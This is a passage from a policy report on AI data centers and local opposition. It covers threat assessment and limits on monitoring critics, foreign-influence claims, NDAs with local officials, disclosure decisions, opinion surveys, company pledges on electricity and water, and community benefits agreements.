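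5. Set a date to review the case, and close it if nothing new has happened.

The man with the envelope shows why the second step matters. He had slipped past a badge reader and named an executive, so the company had to investigate. He might have been planning an attack, suffering from a delusion or passing on something he had overheard. Asking how he knew about the danger would help tell these possibilities apart, but asking what he thought of AI probably would not.

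A threshold for reporting can also be too high. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell police about a ChatGPT user, but leaders decided the case did not meet their standard of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children at a school (Mother Jones, 2026). Local police already knew of other worrying behavior by Van Rootselaar.

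The case shows the weakness of requiring an attack to be imminent before reporting a user, because a person can prepare for months. It does not show how many harmless users OpenAI would have reported under a lower threshold. Under the five steps, a serious case that is not yet urgent stays open with a review date. A specialist could also ask the police whether they know anything that would change the assessment, since each may have information the other lacks.

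Conduct-based assessment depends on people reporting concerns, and many of those best placed to notice a change in a campaigner are other campaigners. They are less likely to call a company they believe is keeping files on them.

### Limits on monitoring

Companies could start by adopting the principles behind rules for police, though these rules do not bind private security teams. According to the Brennan Center, a federal regulation bars several shared criminal-intelligence databases from holding information about a person without reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. It also requires agencies to review each entry at least every five years or delete it. Federal guidance on suspicious activity reports advises against reporting photography and similar lawful conduct unless specific facts make it suspicious.

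| Limit | What the company does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Uses monitoring only to prevent violence and keep people and sites safe | Using the results for lobbying or publicity |
| No tracking of lawful opinion | Notes a protest's time, place and size without names, and opens a file on someone only for a threat or specific conduct | Some early hints about individuals |
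| Short retention | Deletes mistaken reports at once and closed files after a year | Some history if the person returns |
| Legal review | Has a lawyer approve each new file and each report to police, except in an emergency | A few hours |
| An audit | Lets an outsider check a sample of files and publishes the totals | Money, and possibly some embarrassment |

The hardest limit to set is how long to keep records. Threat assessors need records of earlier incidents to recognize escalation, so deleting everything after a month would defeat the purpose of their work, but if nothing were ever deleted, a resident who once shouted at a guard would stay on file for life. A reasonable compromise is to delete a person's records after a set period and restart that period only if the person does something new that is concerning in itself, which would not include attending another protest.

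The Brennan Center called for regular audits of fusion centers, and a company's audit could be simpler. The most useful figures would be how many people the company has files on, how many files it opened because of a threat, how many it closed as harmless and how many it sent to police. Publishing these figures would reveal little to an attacker.

The limits have to cover contractors too, or a company could pay someone else to do what its own staff may not. They should also cover what the company tells the police, because deleting its own file would not retract a report that a fusion center has already passed to agencies across the country.

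### Claims of foreign influence

Some supporters of the AI industry say foreign governments, especially China's, are driving the opposition to data centers. If that were true, companies and police would have more reason to monitor critics.

The main evidence is that some of the posts come from abroad. Industry groups gave Axios examples from accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, repeatedly criticizes data centers in Indiana but is based in Bangladesh, as is a similar page about Kansas. These pages mislead readers about who is speaking. But their location does not show that a government runs them; people abroad also run pages about American controversies for advertising money. The industry groups admitted they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies.

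Several of the posts also repeated American news. One post, about a data center in Georgia and its neighbors' failing water supply, drew on reporting like that of The New York Times. Foreign accounts did not invent the complaint, though they can spread such a story further.

In June 2026, Senator Tom Cotton made a more specific allegation, that the Chinese government ultimately funded a network of left-wing American nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman based in Shanghai. He asked the Justice Department to investigate the network. Investigators can test a claim about funding, and if it is true, the public should know. But Cotton complained in his letter that prosecutors had charged nobody in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026).

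In September, President Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Two days later, Klippenstein reports, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The Foreign Agents Registration Act is narrower than this warning suggests, because it covers people who act at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A resident who opposes a data center for her own reasons does not become a foreign agent just because her opposition might please China.

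The evidence that opposition is largely homegrown is much stronger, and includes the Gallup survey, the hundreds of local groups and the residents who fill public meetings. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, reports that Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition, which fits poorly with the idea that a left-wing network directs it. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country came to her for help.

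Foreign accounts may be amplifying some of the anger at data centers. A company that finds a network of fake accounts should report it to the platform and the FBI, but should not infer anything about the residents who share the posts. Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a planned 40,000-acre data center campus in Utah, accused China of stirring up opposition to it. He later began scaling back the project under public pressure.

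## Deciding what to tell the public

Residents who oppose a data center often complain that they could not find out who was building it, how much water it would use or when officials would vote. Companies reply that such details would help competitors, land sellers or attackers, each of which poses a different risk.

### Sorting information item by item

An operator can take each piece of information separately and ask four questions:

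1. Who outside the company needs it, and for what?
2. Can people already see it, or get it from public records?
3. Would it help someone attack the site or the people there?
4. Would a summary meet the need?

The operator should publish information that people need if it would not help an attacker, and withhold information that would help an attacker if nobody outside needs it. When information is both useful to the public and sensitive, the operator can publish a summary and give the full version in confidence to the few people who need it, such as the fire department. Hiding something that anyone can see from the road protects nothing and makes people trust the operator less.

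| Item | Who needs it | Already available? | Help to an attacker | What to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name | Residents, voters, officials | Often, once someone files a deed or permit | Some, if the tenant has enemies | The name, well before the first public vote |
| Site boundary | Neighbors, surveyors | Yes, in land records | Very little | A full map |
| Power and water use | Utility customers, farmers, planners | Partly, in utility filings | Little as totals, more as a diagram of supply lines | Monthly totals and peaks, without the diagram |
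| Generator emissions | Neighbors, air regulators | Yes, in air permits | Very little | All the figures, and the testing timetable |
| Emergency plans | Fire crews, police, nearby residents | Rarely | A lot, in full | Full plan to emergency services; warnings and evacuation advice to residents |
| Camera positions | Neighbors worried about privacy | Partly, from outside | Some, because a complete map shows the gaps | No map; a look at the masked view for affected neighbors |
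| Guard schedules | Nobody outside | Partly, by watching | A lot | Only that guards are on duty at all hours |
| Server-room layout | Building inspectors, fire crews | No | A lot, especially if it shows where model weights are | Full plans in confidence to inspectors and fire crews; a simplified drawing for everyone else |

Some details reveal more when combined. A permit may list the generators and an aerial photograph may show them, but a drawing that labels what each one powers is much more sensitive than either. Someone from security should therefore read the whole planning application before the company files it, rather than clearing one page at a time. When the company withholds something, it should record the reason, who made the decision and when to review it.

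The hardest decision is whether to disclose the tenant's name. The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf showed that a data center's customers can make it a target, and someone angry at one AI company might go looking for its buildings. But a large tenant's name seldom stays secret. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, said construction workers tell the whole town (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). An operator should plan its security as if everyone knew who the tenant was, which leaves little reason to hide the name from voters.

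Sometimes a developer has no tenant to name yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a lawyer for a proposed data center told officials that several companies were interested in the site and that the developer would choose a partner after winning approval. A developer in that position can at least say that nobody has signed a lease and promise to announce the tenant when somebody does.

### How NDAs with local officials work

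A developer that is still comparing sites usually contacts a town's economic development office and asks officials to sign an NDA before telling them much. Government Technology reports that North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed five minutes after the developer Oppidan emailed its request. Officials may then spend months discussing land, utilities and tax breaks for a project that has only a code name, and residents may first hear of it shortly before a vote.

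Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, refused Talen Energy's request to sign a secrecy agreement and never got his meeting. He learned months later that the company was planning a data center. Most of the agreements that Huangpu (2026) obtained for *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* did not specify what was confidential. One between Amazon and the state's economic development secretary covered anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", and an official who cannot tell what that includes will find it safest to say nothing.

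Public-records laws may override these agreements. Larry Padora, who chairs the Schuylkill County commissioners, signed one after the county's lawyer told the company that residents could request the document anyway. In *‘Out of the conversation’* (Turner, 2026), Chad Schnee, a lawyer who wrote a book on Pennsylvania's records law, says municipal NDAs for data centers have no legal force. The agreements can still keep people quiet. Padora said he talked about the project regularly, but he did not disclose that Amazon was behind it until after the announcement. High feared that an official who signed could be sued by the company for talking or by the public for not talking.

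### Why developers want them, and what critics object to

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, gave Huangpu two reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they know a large company is interested, and competitors can work out a company's business plan from the sites it visits. Both concerns are reasonable early on, but the first no longer applies once the company has bought the land or an option on it.

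Secrecy also gives developers an advantage over the towns. An NDA keeps competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering, so they cannot easily compare the tax breaks it has requested from each. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, argues that companies control information to gain this advantage.

Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, gave a legal reason for using NDAs in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), an NPR report from Louisiana. His company is publicly traded, and news of an unannounced campus could affect its share price. He said an NDA protects officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. That can justify a short silence among a few people. But the risk ends once the company announces the project, so it is equally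 a reason to announce early. Cummins said he would love to stop using NDAs because they feel "sneaky" to people.

Protection from attack is a weaker reason for secrecy than it may seem. The industry representatives whom Saxena, Huangpu and Michigan Public quote mention land, competitors, financing, trade secrets and securities law, but not intruders. Of the information they want to keep private, engineering plans are the main item an intruder would also want. Many states' public-records laws exempt trade secrets and security plans, so an operator can usually keep a server-room drawing confidential while letting a mayor name the tenant.

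Critics object most to the timing of disclosure. *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, by Noël of the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that by the time residents learn of a project, officials may have agreed to tax breaks and developers may have secured permits. Noël also told Huangpu that an official who signs an NDA becomes accountable to the company instead of the voters. But Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, told NPR that companies share more, and with more officials, when they have an NDA, and that without one "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen."

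West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, is a counterexample. Its president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center now under construction. The parish posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and signed contract on its website. Havard would accept an NDA for proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives, which is close to the distinction in the table above.

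### How common they are

Nobody has published a reliable national count of data center NDAs. The best state figure comes from Virginia, where the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in 25 of 31 cases (81 percent). Turner describes the 31 as local governments, while Michigan Public calls them projects. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so the share elsewhere could well be lower.

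In Wisconsin, NDAs covered four of seven major projects, according to Wisconsin Watch's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*. In Pennsylvania, Turner requested records from 30 municipalities. Local officials or staff had signed NDAs for four of the nine data centers on the state's "fast track" permit list. The total is at least five, because Padora's NDA concerned another of the nine, in Kline Township, which stopped answering Turner. Nearly all the other municipalities, which Turner chose largely at random, said they had signed no NDAs. NDAs therefore seem to be most common for the biggest projects, where residents have the most at stake.

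Reporters found that elected officials in Louisiana had signed at least 54 NDAs since early 2024. This widely cited figure covers many types of project, not only data centers.

### Laws, bills and company promises

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have tried to ban or limit these agreements, and business groups have opposed those efforts. By August 21, 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026).

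| Place | What it would do or does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bans state and local NDAs that hide data centers of 100 megawatts or more | Passed both chambers in June 2026, 20–0 and 37–3 |
| Pennsylvania | Denies a tax exemption to developers that do not forswear NDAs | Passed the House 171–31; in a Senate committee as of August 2026 |
| Minnesota | Ends NDAs between developers and local officials | Approved by a House committee |
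| Wisconsin | Bans NDAs but keeps trade-secret protection | Stalled by March 2026 |
| North Dakota | Penalizes companies that sign NDAs with officials | Senate rejected it 32–15 in September 2026 |
| Florida | Regulates data centers' utility costs but still allows NDAs with state agencies | Law since May 2026 |
| Pima County, Arizona | Makes NDAs expire 90 days before a public vote | County policy |

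The Delaware details come from the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) and the vote record in LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The Minnesota House of Representatives reported the committee's approval. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) describes the Wisconsin bill, and Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) describes the Florida law. North Dakota's governor testified that existing transparency laws were enough, according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote* (2026).

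Pima County's rule, which AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* cites as an example, is the most promising compromise. A developer can negotiate for land in private, but residents get all the details three months before officials decide. Diorio, who opposes a blanket ban, has suggested limiting how long NDAs last, so the industry might accept something similar.

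Some companies have moved faster than the legislatures. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made the same pledge in November but kept narrow protections for business information. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* describes NDAs as a growing political liability, and that liability probably explains the change better than any new law.

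These promises may not cover a company's partners. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement as covering "the government agencies we work with on our projects", so a landlord, contractor or law firm could still ask an official to sign an NDA. In Falls Township, Pennsylvania, the 2024 NDA did not name the project's sponsor, and the other signatory was an attorney who has represented Amazon. Saxena reports that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and a state agency. An AI lab that wants its promise to be believed should write it into its contracts with developers.

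### Caledonia and Project Blue

In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its plan for a data center on 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin. The project was code-named Project Nova, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Backs Off New Data Center After Small Wisconsin Town Backlash*. People often cite the project in arguments about secrecy, but Microsoft signed no NDA there, as Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft’s pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026) reports.

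Opponents had other objections too. The site was near farmland and homes, and a petition against the project gathered 2,000 names (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft Scraps 244-Acre Wisconsin Data Center After Fierce Local Pushback*). Neighbors told officials the data center would disrupt their homes and way of life (FOX6, *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build*). Microsoft cited "community feedback" and withdrew before the village board could vote on rezoning the land. Microsoft also had no NDA in nearby Mount Pleasant, where it is building a multibillion-dollar complex, so NDAs cannot explain why one project failed and the other went ahead.

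Secrecy played a larger part in Project Blue, a proposed data center on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 to sell and rezone the land for the developer, Beale Infrastructure. At the time, NDAs kept county officials from naming the company that would use the data center. About five weeks later, the news site Arizona Luminaria used a 2023 county document to identify the company as Amazon Web Services. The developer needed the city of Tucson to annex the site before the data center could get city water, and on August 6 the city council unanimously refused.

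The council voted after the tenant's name had come out, so secrecy was not opponents' only objection to the project. They also objected to its demand for electricity and for water in a desert. Beale responded by pursuing the site outside the city with a cooling design that uses much less water, which addressed the objection about water but not the secrecy. But by August the county had already voted without telling residents who the tenant was, and a late disclosure could not restore the trust lost as a result. The 90-day rule is evidence that the county came to see the secrecy as a problem.

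Comparing more projects helps to separate secrecy from other objections.

| Project | NDA with local officials | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Caledonia, Wisconsin | No | Microsoft withdrew |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | No | Under construction |
| West Feliciana, Louisiana | No | Under construction; residents still worry about water, power and noise |
| Anthony Township, Pennsylvania | The township supervisor refused | The county repeatedly voted against rezoning |
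| Boyce, Louisiana | Yes | Under construction, after an angry town hall |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Yes | The county approved it; the city refused to annex the site |

Projects went ahead both with and without NDAs, and both kinds met opposition. Six well-publicized cases are too few to measure an effect, and news outlets are more likely to cover disputes. The cases still suggest that openness will not win over people who object to the building itself.

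Secrecy can also keep a company from benefiting from good news. At the Boyce meeting, officials and Applied Digital said that an outside study, which the company had paid for, had found the environmental impact would be negligible, then admitted they would not release the study. The crowd booed, and some people shouted about the NDAs. The study may well have been sound, but residents could not check it.

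### Pennsylvania's executive order

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro once promoted fast permits for data centers. On August 18, 2026, he signed *Executive Order 2026-05*, which removed them from the fast track and set new conditions. The order bars agencies under the governor from using nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. It also directs the state's environmental department to show on a public map current permit information for every proposed data center it knows of.

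Other disclosures come from the GRID (Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development) standards. Developers must identify the data center's end users and report the planned building size and acreage, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Gov. Shapiro Releases Full GRID Standards to Protect Pennsylvania*. They must also notify local governments and hold public meetings early enough for people to influence the design. GRID is technically optional, but a developer that refuses to follow it for a site over 25 megawatts will get no state permits until the department has reviewed all its applications, and will not qualify for the exemption from the state's 6 percent sales tax. Meyer (2026) reports in *What Shapiro’s new data center order does* that the administration considers it extremely unlikely that anyone will build on those terms.

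Operating data centers must send the state a report by July 1 each year, starting in 2027. It has twelve items, including:

- energy and water use for each month, with the sources;
- average hourly energy use at peak load;
- forecast demand for the following year;
- steps to prevent air and water pollution;
- the public water system that supplies the site, and any agreements with it.

None of the twelve concerns cameras, guards or the layout of the server rooms. A state can therefore require far more disclosure than most developers volunteer without exposing the details that matter most for security. The water agreements come closest to revealing such details, but an operator could ask to black out a pump location or a valve drawing and still disclose the price and volume.

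The order has gaps. The annual report must name the parent company of the firm that runs the site "or utilizes at least 50%" of it, so a landlord might name itself and omit its tenant. The order does not specify whether the state will publish the reports. The state's existing NDAs remain in force. Most importantly, the ban does not mention townships and counties, which decide on zoning. When Turner asked what the order meant for municipal NDAs, a spokesperson did not answer.

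Even so, Amazon and the developer QTS agreed on December 4 to follow the requirements, according to Jad (2026) in *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements*. Amazon's agreement covers its projects in three northeastern counties. Both companies had earlier obtained NDAs from a supervisor in Salem Township, in the same part of the state.

### How nuclear regulators handled the same problem

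The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, faced a sharper version of this choice after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It took its whole website offline in October 2001 and restored it in stages without some of the earlier material. In 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections at individual plants and temporarily closed its online document library to remove sensitive records.

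The NRC continued to hold public hearings on licenses. People who live near a plant can ask to take part and challenge its safety or environmental effects. If their case depends on sensitive records, they may be able to see those records after agreeing to keep them confidential. The commission later resumed publishing the cover letters of security inspection reports, from which the public can learn whether inspectors found a problem but not what it was. The summaries in the disclosure table work the same way.

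The NRC also withheld too much. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Under a 2004 policy, the commission treated papers about the plant as "official use only", so the public did not learn of the accident until 2007. Residents had a legal right to request a hearing on the NRC's order to the company, but they could not use it because the order was also secret. Zoning votes on projects with code names draw the same complaint, that a hearing is of little use to people who do not know there is anything to discuss.

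This history is good evidence that a regulator can hold hearings on a dangerous site without publishing its guard plans. It gives little support to the claim that secrecy prevents attacks, because nobody knows whether anyone would have used the records, and plants added guards and barriers in the same years. Data centers hold nothing as dangerous as nuclear fuel, so their operators have a weaker case for withholding safety information.

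The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because a data center operator usually decides for itself what is too sensitive to release. At a nuclear plant, a public agency sees the full record and Congress can question the agency's choices, which is how the secrecy around Erwin came under pressure. A data center operator could get some of the same oversight by letting the county's fire chief or an outside engineer read everything it withholds and state publicly whether any of it bears on residents' safety.

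## Engaging residents and campaigners

A company that engages residents discloses what it plans to build and also gives them a chance to change the plan, or to get something in return for living beside the facility. How much influence residents have depends on when the company approaches them, which decisions are still open, and whether anyone can enforce its promises.

### What people object to

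Gallup surveyed 1,000 American adults between March 2 and 18, 2026, and found that 71 percent opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear plant. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 48 percent of the sample strongly opposed a local data center. In April Gallup asked a separate panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18 percent each naming water and energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

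Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults, which asked about the effects of data centers but not whether people wanted one. On the environment, 39 percent thought data centers were mostly bad and 4 percent mostly good. On home energy costs, the split was 38 to 6. More people saw benefits than harm for local jobs (25 to 15) and tax revenue (23 to 12). People who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative than those who had heard a little. This is only a correlation, but it gives little support to the hope that opposition will fade as people learn more.

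*Behind the Backlash*, by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, reports a much more favorable result. In its May survey of 6,872 registered voters, 38 percent would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one. Opposition was far higher in two later surveys, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

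| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | About 25% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 38% | 34% |
| National Security Institute | June | More than 3,200 adults | Under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% |

Wording may explain part of the gap. Gallup asked about data centers "for artificial intelligence", and the National Security Institute's question also mentioned AI. Few of Gallup's respondents took neither side, compared with more than a quarter of Milltown's. Even so, 49 percent of the voters in Milltown's poll wanted a temporary ban on new construction, so a company that quoted only the 38 percent would mislead itself.

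Milltown's most repeated finding is that 8 percent of data center opponents said they knew of one near their home, according to an Axios report carried by the radio station KFGO. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, incorrectly reports that only 8 percent of opponents live near one. Many people may live near a data center without knowing it, since Pew estimates that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one. Bove also gives 8 percent as the share of all Americans who know of one nearby. If both figures are right, opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of a data center near them. The poll shows that opposition has spread well beyond the sites' neighbors, but it doesn't show that the neighbors are unconcerned.

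Researchers disagree about whether people are judging the building or the AI industry. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) used a randomized experiment to compare attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but pass judgment on the whole AI industry when they evaluate a data center. Stephen Ansolabehere of Harvard concludes nearly the opposite in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), where he says people judge data centers like other big industrial projects. In his November 2025 survey of 1,000 people, the expected effect on local quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor he measured, including electricity prices.

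The Annenberg survey complicates the first view. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months, while opinions of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Heavy users of AI, who were more optimistic about it, opposed the centers almost as often as people who never used it. General pessimism about AI therefore cannot explain the rise, although people who already disliked AI may have started to connect AI with data centers.

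Local improvements can win over some people, but probably not everyone. *What's in It for Me?*, by the Washington policy group Third Way, cites a poll in which Americans split 43 to 41 on having data centers in their state, even if the centers used no water and passed no electricity costs to other customers.

### From the first list of neighbors to the complaints line

A company should start by listing the people affected by each of a data center's impacts. Zoning rules often require notice only to owners within a few hundred feet. In open air, sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so generators that measure 60 decibels at 500 feet still measure about 48 at 2,000 feet, which people would notice at night in quiet countryside. Water use may matter to everyone who shares an aquifer, and electricity costs may matter to customers across a utility's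 territory. The list should also include renters and people along the truck route, whom a search of nearby land records would miss.

The company should approach residents and campaigners while it is still comparing sites, because afterward it can only ask them to accept its choice. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew about a proposed campus for a year before a public-records request revealed it. Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, reports that documents showing its full extent emerged days before a rezoning vote. The developer, Mortenson, later said that more engagement was appropriate and that it was considering changes, but by then residents felt lied to and the project was on hold. However, early contact may raise land prices, and it gives opponents more time to organize.

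At the first meeting, residents need to know what can still change and who decides. For an invented campus, the company might hand out a list like this one:

| Question | Can it still change? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build here | Yes, until the vote in June | County board |
| Total power use | No, the tenant's contract fixes it | Company |
| Cooling method | Yes, until March | Company, after hearing residents |
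| Generator positions and test times | Yes | Company and residents' committee, jointly |
| Use of the community fund | Yes | Residents' committee |

Inviting comments on a decision that is already final wastes people's time and makes them doubt the rest of the list. "No data center" is a legitimate answer to the first question, so the company should tell opponents how to make that case to the county board.

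Negotiation requires people who can speak for those affected. A mayor can sign an agreement for the town but not for a neighborhood group, and no group can bind residents who never joined it. Residents also need a lawyer and an engineer of their own choosing, ideally paid for by the company. Otherwise they will have to rely on the company's studies, which they may not be allowed to read, as in Boyce, Louisiana.

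The company then has to put its promises in documents that somebody can enforce, since there may be nobody to enforce a promise that appears only on its website. A noise limit can go in the zoning permit, which the town enforces, and electricity costs can be covered in a rate that the state utility regulator approves. A community fund can go in a community benefits agreement, an enforceable contract between a developer and local groups or a local government.

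Once the site is running, the company should report results using the same measures as its promises. If it promised no more than 45 decibels at the nearest home, the family living there can't check that promise against an annual average for the whole campus. The company should also provide a complaints number that someone answers at night, keep a written log, set a deadline for replying, and appoint an outside person who can review disputes. Staff who answer the phone should report threats to security, but they should not pass on people's names just because they complain often.

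### Advertising, consultation, compensation and shared decisions

Companies can engage people in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control the company gives up.

| Approach | What residents get | What the company gives up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Information the company chose | Nothing but money | People distrust the company |
| Consultation | A hearing | Some time, and perhaps some design choices | Nothing changes afterward |
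| Compensation | Money, services or repairs | Money | The harm is not for sale |
| Shared decisions | A vote or veto on named questions | Control over those questions | The committee represents few of those affected |

Late in 2025, Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements in eight states and Washington, D.C., about what data centers do for local economies, according to Bove. Advertising can correct a false belief about water use, and some messages have increased support in tests. In a test by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 42 percent of voters said that hearing about grid upgrades made them more supportive, and hearing about community benefits also helped. These results may not predict how residents will respond to a nearby project, because people at a public meeting also hear from opponents, and it is easier to call an argument persuasive in a poll than to live next to a data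 center.

Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash* argues that better messaging cannot repair lost trust. Its example is Wisconsin, where the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs in return for up to $3 billion in tax credits. The project has produced about 1,100. Residents who remember that have good reason to want job numbers in a contract, with a penalty for missing them.

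Consultation suits questions that residents can answer better than the company, such as which road the school bus uses. Compensation suits harms the company cannot remove. Shared decisions suit choices that matter much more to the neighbors than to the company, such as when to test generators. A single project may need all three. Advertising alone is least likely to satisfy people who want the project to change.

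### What the companies have promised

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed of the company programs. It makes five commitments, on electricity, water, jobs, taxes, and local training and nonprofits. The company will ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It will publish water use for each of its US data center regions, put more water back into each district than it takes out, and place local liaisons in major data center communities.

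The exact wording of Microsoft's commitments limits what residents can expect from them. Microsoft aims to improve the "water-use intensity" of its data centers, the water used per unit of activity, by 40 percent by 2030. If its activity doubled in that time, total water use would rise by 20 percent even if Microsoft met the target. Microsoft also says it won't ask municipalities to cut their property tax rates, but the promise doesn't cover state sales-tax exemptions. The commitments apply to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so residents near a building it leases should ask whether they are covered.

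Sultan and Hu (2026) report in *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* that OpenAI announced its own program a week later. According to OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026), every Stargate data center site will have a plan based on "community input and local concerns", and each plan will include a promise that OpenAI's operations will not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, OpenAI's partners will spend at least $175 million on local infrastructure and water restoration. In Michigan, the project will pay for a new battery installation. The Michigan site is in Saline Township, so residents there can influence how the campus operates, although the township board's vote against the project did not stop it.

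Anthropic followed with a pledge on February 11, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). The pledge covers two ways a data center can raise bills. One is the cost of new power lines and substations, and Anthropic says it will pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its sites. The other is the effect of extra demand on the market price. If a new campus raises the price by $2 per megawatt-hour in a region that uses 50 million megawatt-hours a year, customers there pay $100 million more a year, even if the campus pays its own bill in full. Anthropic says it will work to bring new power plants online and, until they are running, "estimate and cover" these price increases.

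Anthropic's commitments in *Covering electricity price increases* apply directly to data centers it develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. This weaker wording probably covers the capacity it rents from SpaceX's xAI division.

On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centers need "whether they use the electricity or not", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Without that condition, other customers could end up paying for a power plant built for a data center that closed or never opened. MeriTalk reported that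 more than 200 utilities, developers, states and others had joined by July. But the pledge is non-binding, and Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* found no apparent penalty for breaking it. According to Inside Climate News, utilities and regulators will have to make it effective. Residents can therefore check whether the promise is real by looking at the rate the state regulator has approved.

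OpenAI's 2026 job advertisements for local engagement leads in Ohio and Georgia present engagement partly as a way to reduce opposition. The role in *Community Engagement Lead, Ohio*, which offers $176,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity, includes communications that address concerns, highlight benefits and "reduce risk of opposition". The Georgia advertisement, *Community Engagement Lead, Effingham County*, uses the same phrase. A more general advertisement, *Community Engagement Lead*, defines success partly as "reduced friction", but also requires the employee to turn residents' feedback into guidance for project decisions. The Ohio list of duties omits this task, although the advertisement's summary describes the role as integrating community priorities into development.

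The job advertisements leave open whether the company would reduce opposition by fixing what people dislike or by bypassing the people who object. It would be more informative to know whether the new employee can delay a filing or send a design back for changes. The Ohio and general advertisements also include monitoring "community sentiment", which should follow the same limits as any other monitoring of critics.

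### A signed agreement, clause by clause

In 2001 the developer of a sports and entertainment district around the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles signed a community benefits agreement, a contract with a coalition of more than 30 local groups. Later agreements often copied it, and its main clauses are fairly easy to adapt to a data center.

| Clause | What the Los Angeles developer agreed to | A data center version |
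|---|---|---|
| Parks | Assess local needs and spend $1 million on them | A fixed sum for a project residents choose |
| Wages | Aim for 70 percent of jobs to pay a living wage | A wage floor that also covers guards and cleaners |
| Hiring | Give early notice of jobs to low-income and displaced residents, and help fund training | The same, with a yearly count of local people hired |
| Housing | Make 20 percent of new homes affordable | Temporary housing for builders, so that they do not push up rents |
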